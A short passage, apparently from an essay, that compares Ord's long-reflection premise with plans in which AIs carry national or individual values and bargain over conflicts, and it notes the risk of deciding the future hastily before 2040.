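Ord relies most on the seventh premise, since his reflection would be pointless if someone had already settled the future. The 2017 plan also aims to keep the choice open, but the team that ends the danger could make that choice for everyone. Under Plan A, people might decide much of the future before 2040. Alexander expects that countries would either give their own values to the AIs or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would then bargain over any conflicts. That could preserve much variety, but people would have to choose those values within a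 few years, while almost everything else in their lives was changing.
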